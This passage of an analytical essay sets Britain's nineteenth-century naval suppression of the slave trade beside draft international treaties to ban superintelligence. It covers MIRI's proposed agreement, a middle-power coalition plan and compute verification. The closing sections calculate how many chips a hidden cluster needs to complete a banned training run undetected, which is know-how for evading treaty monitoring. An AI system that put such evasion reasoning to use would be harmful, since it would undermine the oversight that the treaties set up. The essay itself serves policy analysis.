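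Britain also did not force Brazil to abolish slavery itself, which continued until 1888. Under the 1831 law, the hundreds of thousands of people imported since then were legally free, as British officials repeatedly said. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, told the Commons in 1850 that Britain had a right to demand their freedom and even to go to war over it, though he hoped it would not. Brazil's minister in London, Sérgio Teixeira de Macedo, replied to such demands that freeing them would "annihilate the Brazilian Empire". Britain kept raising the matter but did not use force over it, so Brazil, though it gave up future imports, kept almost everyone it had already imported illegally.

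Britain kept the Aberdeen Act in force until 1869, even though Brazil had complied and Aberdeen had offered to repeal it once the trade ended or Brazil signed an acceptable treaty. Palmerston argued in 1858 that Brazil would keep to its policy only as long as Britain held the Act "in reserve". There is little evidence that Brazil needed the threat for so long. The Act remained a grievance in Brazil, whose government had learned that ending the trade was not enough to get it repealed.

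## What the naval campaign cost Britain and what it achieved

Britain had been seizing slave ships for more than forty years when Brazil began to enforce its own ban. The best-known estimate of the campaign's cost, by Kaufmann and Pape, is 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years, and the navy accounts for very little of that. The last column of the table below applies each percentage to a US economy of about $32 trillion.

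| Cost to Britain, 1808 to 1867 | Percent of national income, yearly average | Same share of US GDP today |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05 | $16 billion |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | $29 billion |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | $26 billion |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | $176 billion |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 | $54 billion |
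| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | $173 billion |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 | $74 billion |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 | $77 billion |
| Stated total | 1.78 | $570 billion |

Only the first row shows the cost of making other countries stop trading slaves. The other rows show the costs of Britain's decisions to leave the slave trade and free its own slaves, and Britain would have borne most of those costs even if the navy had never stopped a foreign ship. Some of these losses were larger because rivals kept importing slaves and took over Britain's share of the sugar market.

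The rows add up to 1.95, but the stated total is 1.78. The difference is exactly the 0.17 for exports to West Africa, and Kaufmann and Pape do not explain it. They may have left that row out of the total to avoid counting the same goods twice, since British merchants supplied many of the goods that traders exchanged for captives.

### Checking the estimate

Kaufmann and Pape also do not show how they calculated each row, but other figures in their article allow a rough check of two rows. They put Britain's national debt in 1833 at £800 million, or about 225 percent of national income, so national income was about £355 million. That year Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners. Spread over sixty years, that is £333,000 a year, or 0.09 percent of £355 million, which matches the table.

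The sugar row works in a similar way. Britain taxed foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, and Kaufmann and Pape say this cost consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Eleven years of that cost, spread over sixty years, comes to about 0.27 percent of the same income. The table has 0.24 percent, so this tariff probably explains most of the row.

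Neither item is clearly a cost of suppressing the slave trade. The compensation ended slavery in British colonies and had no effect on foreign ships. Most of the planters were absentee landlords in England, so much of the money moved from British taxpayers to other people in Britain. Part of what consumers paid for sugar also moved between people in Britain, because the tariff kept up the price that those planters received.

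The largest row is harder to check. British ships carried about 40,000 captives a year in the 1790s, going by Britain's share of the trade. If each sold for £50, a round figure, total sales were £2 million a year, or 0.56 percent of £355 million. This is close to the table's 0.55, which suggests that the row may measure sales rather than profit. If so, it is too high, because ships, sailors and capital that left the slave trade could earn money in other trades, and the real loss was only the difference in earnings. The same objection applies to the lost exports and the sugar-carrying trade.

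Whether the campaign deserves its reputation as the most expensive moral action in modern history depends on these rows. Kaufmann and Pape compare its cost with foreign aid. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in aid that the recipient could spend anywhere, and Norway, the most generous, gave 1 percent in aid of all kinds. Britain's naval, legal and diplomatic work cost a much smaller share than either. But even if the lost-trade rows are twice as high as they should be, the corrected total is about 1.1 percent, slightly more than Norway gave. The claim therefore holds despite a fairly large error, but it covers everything Britain gave up and is a poor guide to the cost of enforcement.

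### The navy's bill and its dead

Even the 0.05 percent is uncertain. Applied to a national income of £355 million for sixty years, it comes to about £11 million. National income grew over the period, so the total at that rate must be higher, but it is probably still below Sullivan's estimate in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* that the campaign cost almost £40 million. Sullivan's figure would be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of national income, or $32 billion to $64 billion a year for the United States today.

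Some popular figures are much higher. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* says that the West African operations at their peak involved up to 36 vessels and more than 4,000 men, and took an estimated half of all naval spending, or between 1 and 2 percent of government spending. These two shares are consistent only if the whole navy, then the largest in the world, took no more than 4 percent of the government's budget. Other measures also suggest that half is too high. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), an economics blog post, says that a little over 14 percent of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s. Briefings for Britain's *Britain, Slavery, and Anti-Slavery* (2021), a pamphlet that defends Britain's record and so is unlikely to understate its effort, gives just over 13 percent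 of naval manpower.

The claim has still spread. Lester, a historian of the British Empire, describes how supporters of a memorial to the squadron combined the claim with Kaufmann and Pape's phrase about the most expensive moral action, as though the phrase referred to the patrols. A Daily Mail article then valued half of the navy's budget at as much as £50 billion in today's money.

Kaufmann and Pape put British deaths at about 5,000, mainly from disease. Their figure includes soldiers stationed in West Africa, members of inland expeditions and officials of the mixed court at Freetown, which may be why it is so much higher than Sullivan's figure of about 2,000 seamen. In 1999 they calculated that a proportionate loss for the United States would be 55,000 people. The American population has since grown by about a quarter, so the equivalent today is nearly 70,000, or more than 1,100 a year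 for sixty years. The naval historian Andrew Lambert said in a webinar for History Reclaimed that a sailor in the early nineteenth-century navy was more likely to die on the West African patrol than on any other posting.

### What the patrols caught

The navy captured about 1,600 ships. Estimates of how many people it freed include 150,000 (Marginal Revolution), 160,000 (Royal Museums Greenwich) and nearly 200,000 (The Conversation). About three million people were still carried across the Atlantic as captives after 1807, almost a quarter of everyone the trade ever carried, according to *Bonds of freedom* (Richards, 2025). The navy therefore freed roughly one person for every twenty the slavers transported. At Kaufmann and Pape's average of 525,000 people a decade, slavers carried as many people in three or four years as the navy freed in sixty.

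The navy intercepted a larger share of the ships than of the captives. At 400 people per ship, the freed captives would have filled between 375 and 500 ships, so most of the 1,600 ships the navy took probably had no captives aboard. Three million captives would have filled about 7,500 ships. Adding the ships caught empty gives perhaps 8,600 voyages, of which the navy stopped a little under one in five. As with the empty ships that the mixed courts condemned, nobody can say how many people the navy saved by seizing these empty ships.

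Adding ships did not reliably reduce the number of captives. Kaufmann and Pape count fewer than ten British ships off West Africa before 1835, about fifteen from then until 1843, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. Yet in the late 1840s, after Britain's cut in sugar duties raised demand for slaves, West Africa exported more than 78,000 people a year, close to the record of the 1780s. The trade might have grown even faster without the patrols, so these figures cannot measure the navy's effect. They do show that when demand rose, exports could approach record levels despite a squadron three times its former size.

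*The Long Campaign*, a 2025 paper by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan in Explorations in Economic History, uses new archival data on the patrols to try to separate the effect of enforcement at sea from that of changes in the countries that bought slaves. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, the paper concludes that the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade, and that the large fall came when Brazil passed its law of 1850.

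### One slaver's accounts

Slavers could lose one ship in five and stay in business because a successful voyage paid so well. The slave trader Theodore Canot included the accounts of one voyage in his 1854 memoir, *Captain Canot*. The memoir is not always reliable, but the accounts add up and the prices are believable. In 1827 the schooner La Fortuna brought 217 people to Cuba, where they were sold for $77,469, or about $357 each. The expenses included $8 per captive for government officers in Havana. Counting the sale of the ship at auction, the owners made a profit of about $41,400.

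If the navy had captured the ship, the traders would have lost the roughly $20,700 they had already spent on the vessel, provisions, advance wages and goods to trade for captives. A trader's expected profit is therefore the chance of getting through times the $41,400 profit from a successful voyage, minus the chance of capture times the $20,700 loss.

| Risk of capture | Expected profit | Return on the $20,700 | Price per captive needed to break even |
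|---|---|---|---|
| None | $41,400 | 200% | $166 |
| 10% | $37,260 − $2,070 = $35,190 | 170% | $177 |
| 20% | $33,120 − $4,140 = $28,980 | 140% | $190 |
| 40% | $24,840 − $8,280 = $16,560 | 80% | $230 |

On these figures, the trader expects to lose money only if the risk of capture is above two-thirds. The annual share of known voyages that ended in a mixed court peaked at 39 percent in 1835, and slaving was still very profitable at that rate. Someone who could afford several ships could treat an occasional capture as a business expense.

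The table overstates the trader's profit in one way, because it starts from a voyage that succeeded, and real voyages also failed through shipwreck, disease or revolt. High profits would also attract competitors, who would bid up the price of captives in Africa and push it down in Cuba until the typical voyage earned much less than La Fortuna did.

With thinner profits, the last column matters more. A rise in the risk of capture from 10 to 40 percent raises the break-even price by $53, or 30 percent, if other costs stay the same. Traders then stop sailing unless buyers pay more. A patrol could therefore reduce the slave trade without making it unprofitable, by making captives too expensive for some planters. How much it reduced the trade depended on how many planters stopped buying at the higher price, and probably few did when sugar and coffee sold well.

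### Modest success or 80 percent?

Gwee and Tan's conclusion seems to contradict Kaufmann and Pape, who credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the slave trade and attribute the rest to independent French and American decisions to stop importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape cite the historians David Eltis and Leslie Bethell for this. But Eltis counts only 1,635 ships condemned by the courts of all countries over the whole period, far too few for captures alone to have ended 80 percent of the trade.

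Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a British effort. Gwee and Tan use "modest" to describe the patrols' effect on the trade at sea. Kaufmann and Pape ask which government made each importing country stop, and they count Brazil in 1850 and Cuba in 1867 as cases of British coercion. By mid-century, nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slaving voyages sailed under the Brazilian or Portuguese flag, according to Marginal Revolution, so crediting Britain with Brazil's law means crediting it with ending most of the remaining trade. Gwee and Tan treat the same law as a change on the buyers' side, although they accept that the Aberdeen Act helped bring it about.

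The broader definition is more useful for judging the whole campaign because the navy played a part in Brazil's decision. If imports would otherwise have stayed near their 1848 level of 60,000 people a year, three or four years of the Brazilian ban spared as many people as the navy freed in sixty years. Imports might well have fallen somewhat without the ban, since planters had just bought so many slaves, but after a few more years the ban would still have spared more people than the navy freed.

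Still, 80 percent overstates what Britain achieved alone. It gives Britain full credit for Cuba, where falling sugar prices, Spanish enforcement and the American Civil War all contributed, and for Brazil, where a stronger state kept the trade from returning. It also treats a trade that ended in 1850 as though Britain had ended it in 1807, even though more than two million people crossed the Atlantic as captives between those years.

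### Why Parliament kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape ask why a country would accept a cost of almost 2 percent of national income for sixty years, with little success for most of that time. Their table makes this somewhat less puzzling, because governments mainly had to defend only the cost in its first row year after year. Parliament decided once to leave the slave trade and once to free the slaves, and bringing the squadron home would not have restored the lost business.

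The public knew that abolition was expensive. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, although they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. By one projection, the £20 million for slave owners required taxes to rise by 4 percent for ten years. The government borrowed the money and, according to Marginal Revolution, made the last payments on that debt in 2015.

Kaufmann and Pape argue that the main supporters of abolition were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. They also saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, which kept Dissenters out of universities and many public offices. So they were trying to reform England as much as to help Africans. In 1851 the Unitarian minister Russell Lant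 Carpenter applied this reasoning to America: "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us."

After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. At elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties' shares of the vote differed by only 4 to 16 percentage points. A government that lost the Dissenters' support could lose power, and no large group of voters was demanding an end to the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral cause but, unlike in an ordinary political bargain, cannot count on its supporters' votes on anything else.

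Most Dissenters already voted for the Whigs, later the Liberals, and a party can often neglect voters who have nowhere else to go. But the events of 1841 show that they could still do damage. The Whig government proposed to cut the extra duty on foreign sugar, much of it slave-grown. Sir Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, took the abolitionists' side, 33 Whig members deserted, and the government fell.

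Five years later Parliament made the cut anyway. Cheaper sugar was popular, and this was the only time a mass movement formed on the other side. *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (Huzzey 2010) describes the debate as a split among opponents of slavery rather than a simple defeat of abolitionism by free trade. Some thought free workers would outproduce slaves in an open market, while others thought slavery could be profitable and that its punishment would come outside the market. Still, the vote suggests a limit to what the public would pay. High sugar prices cost consumers at least £5 million a year, many times the cost of the patrols, and they put up with this for about a decade.

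Officials and ministers also kept the campaign going. The Foreign Office had a Slave Trade Department from 1821, and the abolitionist James Stephen held senior posts in the Colonial Office until 1847. The navy was less keen, and senior admirals were still complaining in 1849 and 1850 that the African squadron took ships they needed elsewhere. According to McGregor's thesis, Palmerston supported suppression for most of his career and called it his proudest achievement. McGregor finds that he acted from humanitarian feeling and a sense of duty as well as for Britain's economic and imperial interests.

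In 1850 William Hutt, a member of Parliament who had led an inquiry into the patrols' effectiveness, introduced a motion to end them. He had asked the Commons in 1845 how the British would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smuggling vessels. The 1850 motion would have passed if 40 members had changed sides. Lambert describes the Liberals as evenly divided over the patrols. Kaufmann and Pape think national prestige helped to defeat the motion, because other countries by then associated Britain with the cause and withdrawal would have looked like failure.

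Gwee and Tan studied how members voted on ending the patrols and found that those who supported the patrols did so mainly because they opposed the slave trade on principle. This fits the fact that the patrols brought Britain no direct economic benefit. The 1850 vote is harder to interpret, though, because Palmerston and the prime minister had threatened to resign if they lost, so some members must have voted to keep the government in office.

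The two explanations are also closer than they seem. A member with many Dissenters in his constituency could vote for the patrols out of conviction or out of fear for his seat, and the recorded vote would look the same. In both cases the vote came from someone's principles, whether the member's or his voters'. The difference would have mattered if voters had lost interest, because a Parliament that acted out of conviction could have continued the patrols for a time without their support, while one that feared for its seats would soon have brought the squadron home.

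## Two draft agreements to ban superintelligence and how they treat non-members

Britain worked out its rules for foreign slave ships over decades, through treaties and court cases. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have tried to write the rules for reluctant states before any ban exists. Under one proposal, the United States and China would stop first and then bring in all other states. Under the other, smaller states would begin and put pressure on the United States and China.

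The first proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in November 2025, contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They offer it as an example for governments to adapt and describe many of its numbers as guesses. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters warned that they were "not policymakers" and not well versed in international law.

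### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit the computing:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips | Time on 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Up to a week | Up to 2 minutes |
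| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The times assume the chips work at half their top speed. The limit for post-training, the further training that developers give an existing model, is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, mainly because anyone can already download many powerful models and try to improve them.

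These limits are below the scale at which developers already train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale without a special exemption, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars.

### Chips and research

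Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. The owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. As the table shows, a cluster too small to fall under this rule would need about two years to complete a banned training run.

That margin would shrink if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers would need 1/81 as much computing after four years, and 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years.

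Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think AI would otherwise keep advancing through better algorithms even if nobody used more chips. Their draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Members also could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

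The research rules are also the hardest to apply to outsiders. MIRI accepts that researchers might move to a country outside the agreement and that, in the extreme case, progress there could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. It expects that a state with few chips would need many years to get that far.

### What happens to a state that stays out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. So the draft needs a way to deal with other countries.

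It starts by denying non-parties chips. Members would normally refuse to sell a non-party any AI chips or the equipment for making them. They would also need the coalition's permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Withholding that permission would cut a country off from much of modern electronics, a far heavier penalty than losing AI chips. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a member's data centre, unless the coalition stopped that too.

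MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties, so that companies in those states could not undercut competitors that pay to comply. It expects the chips that non-parties already own to break down or become obsolete, but this would take years and so would matter little in a crisis.

If a non-party kept pursuing superintelligence, members would use diplomacy, then trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. They could also appeal to the UN Security Council. Except in an emergency, they would have to try such measures before using force.

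The draft's last step is "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. It would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the operation to take territory or change a government. MIRI's *Summary* describes such operations as "narrow, targeted". Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a non-member under attack would have made no such promise.

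The draft treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the builders intended. The equipment clauses against slave ships rested on a similar presumption.

### Who would decide that a breach had occurred

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would handle the details. In an emergency the director-general could change the training limits at once, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

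A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unconvincing, the Council could order an inspection, and the accused would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then found a breach, it could impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions.

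This could work for a dispute between two ordinary members. But if the United States or China were accused, it could block both the inspection and the finding, because the draft does not require a Council member to step aside in its own case. The Council would do nothing if it were divided, whereas the mixed courts could draw lots to settle a disagreement.

Under Scher and colleagues' partial answer, each of the two governments would keep watching the other with its own intelligence services and could act alone. The draft lets any member take protective action on its own judgement, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. An attacker with a seat on the Council could veto criticism of itself. This arrangement is probably realistic, since no treaty can stop a powerful state from doing what it thinks its survival requires, but it gives non-members little protection. Only members can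 bring a complaint, so a non-member bombed by mistake would have to persuade a member to complain for it.

### What membership offers

A state that joined could keep its AI chips, buy more and use them under supervision. MIRI's draft would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and give poorer countries technical help. The Council's members would fund the regular budget. This is a good bargain for a country that had no prospect of building frontier AI anyway.

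A country with real ambitions in AI would have more to lose by joining. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve even its medium-sized training runs. If it later wanted to leave, it would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms make the coalition safer once a state has joined, but they also give a hesitant government a reason to stay out.

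Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but accepts international inspections under a separate deal that includes the United States.

### A coalition of middle powers

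MIRI's draft depends on two rival governments. The second plan tries to start without them by organising the middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines these as places that host no frontier developer but can influence how companies use AI, for example through the size of their markets. The plan's drafters think such countries now face a "Vassal's Wager". They can ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence once it has superintelligence, but they have almost no control over whether it avoids a catastrophe while developing it.

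The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would also press other states to accept training limits and inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

If a state went ahead with dangerous AI research outside that system, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo and then complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the red lines and the penalty for crossing each in advance, and all members would act together, so that a superpower could not easily single one out for revenge. In extreme cases, members would treat AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves before the research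 succeeded.

Fixed penalties would leave less room for argument about how to respond. But someone would still have to establish that a state had done something that triggers a penalty, and a superpower outside the agreement would have no reason to admit inspectors.

The plan offers a reluctant state fewer direct benefits than MIRI's draft does. A member would keep trading with the rest of the coalition, avoid the penalties and have partners to share the burden of any retaliation. A superpower that joined would also gain help against its rival. The drafters hope that one superpower will eventually join for that reason, leaving the other so isolated that it joins too.

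In the earlier example of three racing states, a holdout's gain from continuing doubled when its last rival stopped. So when the first superpower joined, the coalition's penalties against the second would have to at least double too. They might, because the first would bring its own market, technology and armed forces. But if they did not, the second superpower would have more reason to continue than before.

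### Leverage over the United States and China

In theory, the middle powers could severely disrupt the chip supply. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, but MIRI's account of the industry shows that they depend heavily on foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Two of the three main suppliers of the specialised memory these chips use are South Korean. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan all joined, American companies would struggle to get new chips. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan would be risking its survival.

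*Challenges to Chokepoints* says that nobody has tested how much influence such positions give. It looks at negotiations from 2022 to 2024 in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of some older ASML machines to China. The Dutch government imposed the restrictions, which suggests that a superpower can use a middle power's chokepoint more easily than the middle power can. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made in other countries with American technology.

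China is less exposed to a chip embargo than the United States because it has had to manage without EUV machines. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC pays 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to make comparable chips on older machines, and that as few as 20 percent of those chips work. This still gives China a small supply of near-frontier chips. Even if the coalition also refused to sell China the older machines, an embargo would probably hurt the United States more at first, and an American government would see the coalition as helping China, whatever its members intended.

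The coalition could also close its markets to American and Chinese AI. This would greatly harm its members, since they would lose most of the best models. Brookings reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Middle powers saw how easily the United States could cut them off, and if they banned AI imports, they would cut themselves off in much the same way.

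The plan's threshold for economic output is less of a problem. The Alliance of Democracies, a group led by the former NATO chief Anders Fogh Rasmussen, has proposed a "D7" of democracies that would jointly defend against economic coercion. Its members would account for about 30 percent of the world economy, well above the threshold, though the D7 would invest in AI rather than ban it. The population threshold, about 1.6 billion people, is harder to reach. Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly half that, so the coalition would need India or several other large developing countries.

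Keeping the members together would be harder still. The Lowy Institute lists recent cases of superpowers punishing countries one at a time, such as China's 80 percent tariff on Australian barley in 2020, imposed after Australia called for an inquiry into the origin of the coronavirus. The plan's drafters accept that the United States could pressure members separately and that their first version did not address this. They suggest very heavy penalties for deserting the coalition, but they rely mainly on members believing that superintelligence would end their independence even if it went well.

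Others think middle powers should use their influence differently. Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks siding with either superpower is the most coherent path for many of them. Forethought, a research group, expects American companies to build superintelligence and advises democratic middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for guarantees. This advice accepts the Vassal's Wager and tries to improve its odds. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* is closer to the plan. It argues that both superpowers put their economic interests before AI safety, so the best hope is a "reluctant coalition" of middle-sized countries.

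The coalition has some leverage, but probably too little to make a determined superpower stop. It could have more effect on a government that already had doubts, by giving it another reason to stop. The drafters think economic pressure could be enough only if it comes early. They expect that a superpower might accept complete isolation once it believed superintelligence was near. One drafter hopes that sanctions would at least give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, but it is hard to see how that would work against two nuclear powers. Even Britain used force over the slave trade only against much weaker states.

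### Do governments have the will?

Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for their agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Supporters of a ban reply that winning the race would be in no one's interest. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also holds that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that might persuade the United States to race: that superintelligence would give decisive military power, and that states put survival first. It argues that if these beliefs are true, a race is extremely dangerous, because a rival that expected to lose everything might go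 to war first, and the winner might lose control of its own system.

The war risk follows fairly directly from those beliefs. The risk of losing control follows only if one also believes that nobody yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. A government that trusts its engineers to do so can accept the rest of the argument and still race to build it, especially if it thinks its lead is large enough to avoid a war. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. That is reasonable, but it will persuade only those who accept that the chance is that high.

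They also suggest building up to a ban in stages, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles the secure communication channels in the second stage, but it commits neither side to go further.

A government might also ban superintelligence at home but refuse to enforce the ban abroad. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers this possibility and argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the ban on other states. Britain's refusal to fight France or the United States over the slave trade gives some reason to doubt this. A government that feared for its own survival might be bolder than Britain was, but it would also have to fear war with the states it was trying to stop.

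### Members that leave or cheat

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that example, and because of it their draft would require a state to give up its large clusters before leaving. A state leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse, and the other members would then have to decide whether to attack. The commentary mentions stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

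The draft also lets members keep a great deal of computing power. As the table shows, 100,000 H100s could pass the training limit in about three hours. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, because a cheat might then need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their choice makes the agreement easier to accept but leaves less time to respond to a breach.

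A superpower's allies could also cheat. *The Closing Window* notes that the United States and China could now bring most of their allies into an agreement, but that this would become harder if more states developed advanced AI or stopped aligning with either side.

### Lessons from the International Criminal Court

Most AI developers are private companies, so a government can also break the agreement by letting a company ignore it. Under MIRI's draft, each member is responsible for punishing companies and researchers. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) proposes learning from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

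Pearce thinks two of the ICC's rules would be useful. The first is complementarity, which lets the court act only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to prosecute, so governments keep the first chance to enforce the law. The second gives members detailed duties to cooperate with the court. An AI case might need this cooperation because the company, its developers and its data centre could all be in different countries. He is particularly concerned about companies that do banned work in a country with lax rules and then profit from it elsewhere. No single national regulator can review everything a company does abroad, so he wants some form of international oversight.

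He does not expect states to put AI development under an international criminal court, and he notes that the ICC tries people, not companies. A bigger limitation here is that neither the United States nor China has joined, so the court has the same problem with powerful outsiders that an AI ban would have. The court's rules would be more useful against a member that signs the agreement and then shelters offenders. They would also fill a gap in the slave trade treaties, whose mixed courts could not punish crews. Scher and colleagues go further in a footnote, suggesting that members consider making the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence a crime against humanity.

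### A ban without an end date

MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success in solving problems of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods work, and governments can control misuse. They leave the exact conditions open.

Some critics think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work but would not rely on it, because early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might already be unsafe to use. They write that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Leaders could also end a long halt early if the problem proved easier than expected.

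Uncertainty about alignment is a fair reason not to set a date in advance for relaxing the ban. But the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, so either could keep the ban in place for reasons of its own, such as holding back a competitor. Britain similarly kept the Aberdeen Act in force long after Brazil had complied. Members would review the agreement every three years, but the Council would decide on any changes.

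### The power of the enforcers

The draft would give two governments much control over everyone else's AI. Their inspectors would approve training runs, and their officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without a ban perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers and control by several countries.

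If superintelligence is as near and as powerful as they believe, that comparison favours the ban. It is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because the surveillance would begin at once. Nor does it justify limiting the Council to two countries. Many middle powers fear American or Chinese domination, and the draft would put them under the joint supervision of both countries. The middle-power plan would spread control more widely, at least until a superpower joined. Scher and colleagues leave room for other countries on the Council, but each new member would bring another veto, making it harder to find any country in breach.

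## Verifying that no banned AI training is taking place

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Governments would have to find the chips to enforce either rule, and how hard that is depends on how many chips a cheat needs to hide.

### How large a hidden cluster has to be

According to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, an H100 has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Chips lose time waiting for data, so a realistic rate in training is about 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and finish a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

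The table gives the same calculation for other clusters and for Nvidia's next-generation B200 chip, which is about 2.25 times as fast.

| Chips in the hidden cluster | Power draw with H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP on B200s | 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 2.2 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 13 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 31 hours | 9.5 months |

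MIRI's own estimate for 16 H100s is two years instead of five, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and slightly better use of the chips.

A limit written in H100-equivalents would still cover faster chips, since about seven B200s would count as 16 H100s. But faster chips would let a violator fit the same computing power into a smaller building.

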